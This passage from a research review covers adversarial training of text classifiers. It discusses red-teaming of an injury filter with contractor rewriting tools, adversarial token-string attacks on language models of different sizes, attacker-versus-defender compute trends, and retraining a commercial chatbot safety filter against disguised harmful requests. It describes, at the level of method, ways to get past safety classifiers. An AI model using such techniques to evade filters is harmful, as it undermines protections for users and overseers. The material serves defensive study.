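The last column shows why adversarial text needs new labels. Contractors were supposed to submit a snippet only if they believed it described an injury, yet fewer than half of the handwritten snippets were labeled as describing one. Paraphrasing seems to have removed many of the remaining injuries. The tool in the third round highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

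For the final comparison, every classifier was trained on the same number of snippets and rejected anything it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to involve injury. This strict threshold hardly affected story quality. Raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones just over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

The ordinary test used 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 described injuries.

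| Measure | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated injuries among accepted sentences | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining did no visible harm on ordinary text, but there is no good evidence that it helped either. The confidence intervals for the two estimated injury rates both start at zero and overlap almost completely. Failures are so rare that it would take about a million labelled snippets to show reliably that retraining had halved the rate.

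The time to find a failure is a much more sensitive measure, because attackers search where failures are likely. The team estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier would cost about $10,000 in labelling by random sampling and about $8 with a contractor using the tool. The doubling in time after retraining is also well outside the margin of error. With the tool, the 95% intervals were 12 to 14 minutes before retraining and 24 to 29 minutes after.

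But this measure depends on the attackers and their tools. With the tool, attackers took 26 minutes to find a failure of the final classifier, only six minutes longer than they took to find one of the original classifier by hand, so the better tool cancelled most of the gain from retraining. A fair comparison needs the same attackers and tools for every classifier. Ziegler and colleagues therefore assigned each contractor a random classifier each day, without saying which one.

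They also tested each classifier on the snippets that had fooled the others. Later classifiers caught most of the snippets aimed at earlier ones, while snippets aimed at the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Retraining apparently fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The labels limit how precise these results can be. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. The "unsure" option was also left out of the test by mistake, and as a result many borderline snippets counted as injuries.

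### The team's later assessment

The researchers later wrote that their original announcement had been too positive. They had hoped for a classifier that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, but they fell well short. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them produced a snippet in which a character clearly dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

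In a second check, the classifier would have accepted more than 99% of the held-out snippets from the third round at an ordinary threshold of 50%, although most of them described injuries. It had apparently learned to score such text slightly higher, which was enough to cross the very strict threshold, without learning to recognise the injuries.

The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier picking up telltale signs of the contractors' rewriting. This is the text version of resisting old adversarial examples but not fresh ones. They suggested three changes:

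- Use much shorter rounds. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting snippets with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked.
- Reward contractors for blatant failures. The instructions had encouraged them to push the score as low as possible, which led to ambiguous injuries.
- Choose a task in which a weak model wouldn't fail by accident. Many of the classifier's failures probably came from not understanding the story, and a larger model would fix some of them without any adversarial training.

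Another suggestion from a discussion with the team was to choose a task where both false positives and false negatives matter. In the injury task, rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences barely mattered, so the threshold could be strict. This made even the first classifier look nearly perfect on ordinary text and left little room to measure progress. A team member agreed that such a task might have been a better choice, but pointed out that the classifiers hardly differed at looser thresholds either.

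### Language models of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) automated the whole cycle, which let them run many more rounds. They turned language models into classifiers for six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the less harmful of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, though they retrained the Qwen2.5 models only up to 7 billion.

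The attacks add a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text. In the password and word-length tasks, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the relevant words, so the attack can't change the correct label. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Each round began with an attack on 200 training texts, and the results were added to a pool. The current model was then trained on 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool. Once the pool held more than 800, the selection favoured recent examples and those with a high loss. The attack also increased from 8 search steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon finds almost no adversarial examples to train on.

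The researchers tested each version with new attacks on held-out texts. The success rate of a 128-step attack, twice the maximum length used in training, fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks after five rounds. More rounds brought attack success below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

These results look far better than those for the injury classifier, but the attack is much narrower. Learning to ignore a strange string at the end of a text is probably far easier for a model than learning to handle everything a person might write.

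Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attack success fell from nearly 100% against the smallest Pythia model to below 20% against the largest, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total.

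The tests with unfamiliar attacks show how far the robustness extends.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| strong, uses gradients | weaker, uses no gradients | robustness carried over at every size |
| random strings | strong, uses gradients | success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models; large models benefited less |
| string at the end | string 90% of the way through | carried over well for large models, slowly or only partly for small ones |
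| string at the end | string at the start | no size was reliably robust |

The last row is the most worrying because changing only the position of the string undid most of the protection. The search method was the same in training and testing.

### Whether the attacker or the defender gains more

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side gets from additional computing power. For a given model, let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation needed to attack one text with a 2% chance of success. Their trend lines have roughly the form

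A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1

If the slope s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute the attacker needs. At every model size in the study, doubling both sides' compute favored the attacker. The slope was even worse for the defender against an attack that wasn't used in training.

Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour, so the researchers suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from a few tasks and one main attack. The slope also doesn't show which side has the absolute advantage, because the defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every text.

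Attack success also rises smoothly with the attacker's computation, κ. If p is the success rate, the fitted lines correspond to

p/(1 − p) = cκᵃ

where c and a are constants for a particular model and attack. With a = 1, doubling the computation would raise a success rate of 2% to about 3.9%, and one of 50% to about 67%. A low success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much computation the attack used. A defender can run attacks at several strengths and use the curve to estimate what a better-funded attacker could do.

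### Retraining against live threats

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of retraining a classifier in commercial use. The classifier has 1.7 billion weights and screens messages to and from chatbots for harmful content. When staff confirm that a new kind of harmful message is getting through, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps all the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new classifier from the base model on the data from every round.

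The table gives F1 scores for the six threats. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 100.

| Threat, in order of the rounds | First version | Just before its round | Just after | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests, first kind | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
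| Misinformation about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Disguised requests, second kind | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Disguised requests, third kind | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

Each round of retraining fixed the threat it targeted, and later rounds hardly weakened the earlier fixes. But earlier rounds gave little protection against the next threat, raising the score on it by only 3 to 11 points, while the round that trained on it added 11 to 74. The high scores were also measured on new examples of known threats, which are an easier test than attacks designed to fool the retrained classifier.

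This system's main advantage is speed. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the company's manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without passing them to staff. The exception was an attack in a language for which the generating models wrote poor training data.

The fifth threat shows why both kinds of error matter. The first version of the classifier caught 97.38% of the harmful messages of this kind, but it also blocked 66.87% of the harmless messages written in the same style. A tester who counted only false negatives would have missed this problem. After retraining, the classifier caught 97.70% of the harmful messages and blocked only 1.71% of the harmless ones.

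### Results against new attacks

Other recent studies report progress over several rounds, but the gains are often smaller when the attacker responds to each update. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated new phrases after each round to mislead a film-review classifier, then added them to its training data. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to only 48%. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) updated a chatbot filter's rules in each round instead of retraining a model. The final filter blocked 45% of attacks and rejected almost no harmless messages. *EvoMail* (2025) reports that the F1 score of a spam and phishing detector rose from 78 to nearly 89 over ten rounds.

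The robustness gained depends on the strength of the attacks used in training, as it does with images. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) trained a detector of machine-written text against an attacker with a limited number of queries. Raising the query limit from its lowest to its highest setting cut the success rate of paraphrasing attacks from 10.80% to 3.45%.

A weak attack can also end training too early. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes retraining models that score the quality of chatbot answers, with about 1,000 new adversarial examples per round. The researchers stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked. It made sense to stop using that attack, but a stronger or different one might still have found failures.

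### Which measures carry over from images

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | a norm and a budget ε | a list of permitted edits, or no limit |
| Correct label after the attack | usually the original label | often needs a new human judgement |
| Unseen attacks | other search methods and norms | other positions, wording and topics |
| Cost of a new failure | gradient steps or queries | working time, queries or computation |

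The fixed ε is the main thing that doesn't carry over to text. Without a limit on what an attacker may write, a patient person will probably find some failure in any current text classifier, so robust accuracy in the strict sense would be close to zero and wouldn't help to compare classifiers. The success rate of unseen attacks is still informative. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies whether training against one family of attacks protects against others.

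Image researchers plot robust accuracy against ε, the limit on the size of the change. Text researchers can partly replace ε with the effort needed to find a new failure, by plotting the number of failures found against the time or computation spent. Both curves show how quickly a defence weakens as the attacker's resources grow.

Cost is a weaker measure than distance, though, because better tools can quickly lower it. Athalye and colleagues' objection to counting slower attacks as robustness applies here. At the same hourly rate, doubling the search time for the injury classifier raised the cost of finding a failure from about $8 to about $16, which would hardly deter anyone with a serious reason to attack. A defender should compare the cost with what a failure would be worth to an attacker, and measure it again whenever better attack tools appear.
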